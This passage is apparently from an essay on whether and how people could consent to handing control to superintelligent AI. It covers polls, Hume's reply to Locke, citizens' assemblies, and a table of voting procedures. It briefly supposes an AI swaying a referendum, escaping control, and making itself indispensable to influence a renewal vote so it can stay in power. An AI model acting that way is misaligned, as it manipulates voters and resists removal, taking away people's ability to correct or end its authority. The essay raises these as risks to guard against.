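People can call control important without giving anything up, so such answers don't show what they would sacrifice for it. Quinnipiac's September poll came closer, finding that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, asked who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Eighty-one percent wanted both AI and a human, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone. But those who chose both could keep a human involved without giving up the AI's accuracy. To find out what people think of version 1, a pollster would have to ask whether they would give up 100,000 lives a year to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent AI rule.

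### The complaint that nobody voted for the race

Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises the AI industry, argues that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people" (Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*). Lovely raised the same complaint with Dario Amodei, asking whether Americans, or the people of any country, would vote to build a technology designed to replace their labour. Lovely also asked whether any public would allow AI systems to improve themselves if the question were put to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. Lovely thinks the answer to each question is no.

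Companies could reply that nobody voted for cars or the internet either. In a free country people may build things unless the law forbids it, and elected governments have had years to forbid this. Locke argued similarly that anyone who uses a country's roads tacitly accepts its government. David Hume answered that this is like saying a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

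Hume's answer is stronger for superintelligence than for cars. Voters who came to dislike cars could restrict them, and many cities have. Voters may not be able to restrict a system that escapes control, so a government's failure to act is a poor substitute for their permission. But the polls support only part of Lovely's complaint, because they show that most Americans oppose building superintelligence, not AI development in general, and most of the polls come from one country.

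### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike a poll, a citizens' assembly lets a randomly chosen group study a question and hear from experts before deciding. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it, and 66 percent of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss how to deal with online falsehoods, and 447 took part in small online groups.

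In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They think the American and Chinese governments would each accept a slower pace if it could trust the other to keep to it. Outside evaluators could check what the companies do, but evaluators the companies engage can't reassure a rival government. The assembly would be a witness both governments could believe. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, also wants global and local assemblies to become part of international AI governance.

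An assembly can make a better-informed decision than a poll, but it has a weaker claim to speak for everyone. In a global assembly of 100 people, each member would stand for 80 million, and at least 90 of the world's roughly 195 countries would have no member. In Ireland the assembly advised and the whole electorate decided. The same arrangement would suit AI, though Landemore and Tang want their assembly to set a pace that people can change, not to approve a permanent transfer of control.

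### Four ways to authorise a transfer

| Procedure | Citizens who vote no | People not yet born | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum decided by a simple majority | Up to half must obey | No say | No say |
| Referendum needing two-thirds | Up to a third must obey | No say | No say |
| Treaty, with a vote in every member country | Up to half in each country must obey | No say | May stay out, but the AI may still affect them |
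| Authority that lapses unless voters renew it every five years | Must obey until they win a later vote | Vote once they are old enough | No say |

A simple majority can be very narrow. In 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6 percent to 49.4, on a long and confusing question. Canada's Supreme Court later ruled that the rest of the country would have to negotiate independence only after a clear majority on a clear question. Turnout also matters. The 52 percent of voters who chose to leave the European Union in 2016 were only 37 percent of the British electorate. Unlike Britain, which could apply to rejoin, the citizens in version 2 could not reverse their decision.

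Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect the alliance against a narrow result and some persuasion. If 45 percent of voters favoured signing and an AI campaign added 10 points, the agreement would win a simple majority but fall well short of two-thirds. The stricter rule would be unfair for most laws because it lets a minority keep things as they are. That bias is reasonable for an irreversible transfer, since supporters who lose can try again. Even so, 333 million of the alliance's citizens could lose their self-government against their will, and if the right to self-government belongs to each of them, no majority is large enough to give it up.

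A treaty follows the rule that no people can bind another, but the more peoples that must agree, the less likely it is to pass. If ten countries each had an 80 percent chance of approving version 2, all ten would approve it only about 11 percent of the time. A superintelligence that would affect the whole world would need the agreement of 195 countries, and even if each had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only about 14 percent of the time. A supporter of handover would object that one small country could then deny everyone else enormous benefits, but a people that holds a right can refuse even in that case.

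Legislatures have long controlled armies by granting authority for limited periods. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and Britain's parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act at least every five years. In both cases, elected representatives can end the authority by not renewing it. Under five-year renewals, an AI could run the alliance's hospitals with the consent of nearly everyone old enough to vote, and no citizen would wait more than five years after turning 18 for a say.

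As long as a no vote would really end the AI's authority, people have delegated that authority, not ceded it. They don't need to waive the constraint, so the dispute between Mill and Nozick needn't be settled first. But the AI would have five years to make itself indispensable and, if it wanted to stay, strong reason to influence the vote. The alliance would therefore need to keep a way of running the hospitals without the AI, and test it before each vote, so that people could vote no without losing the hospitals.
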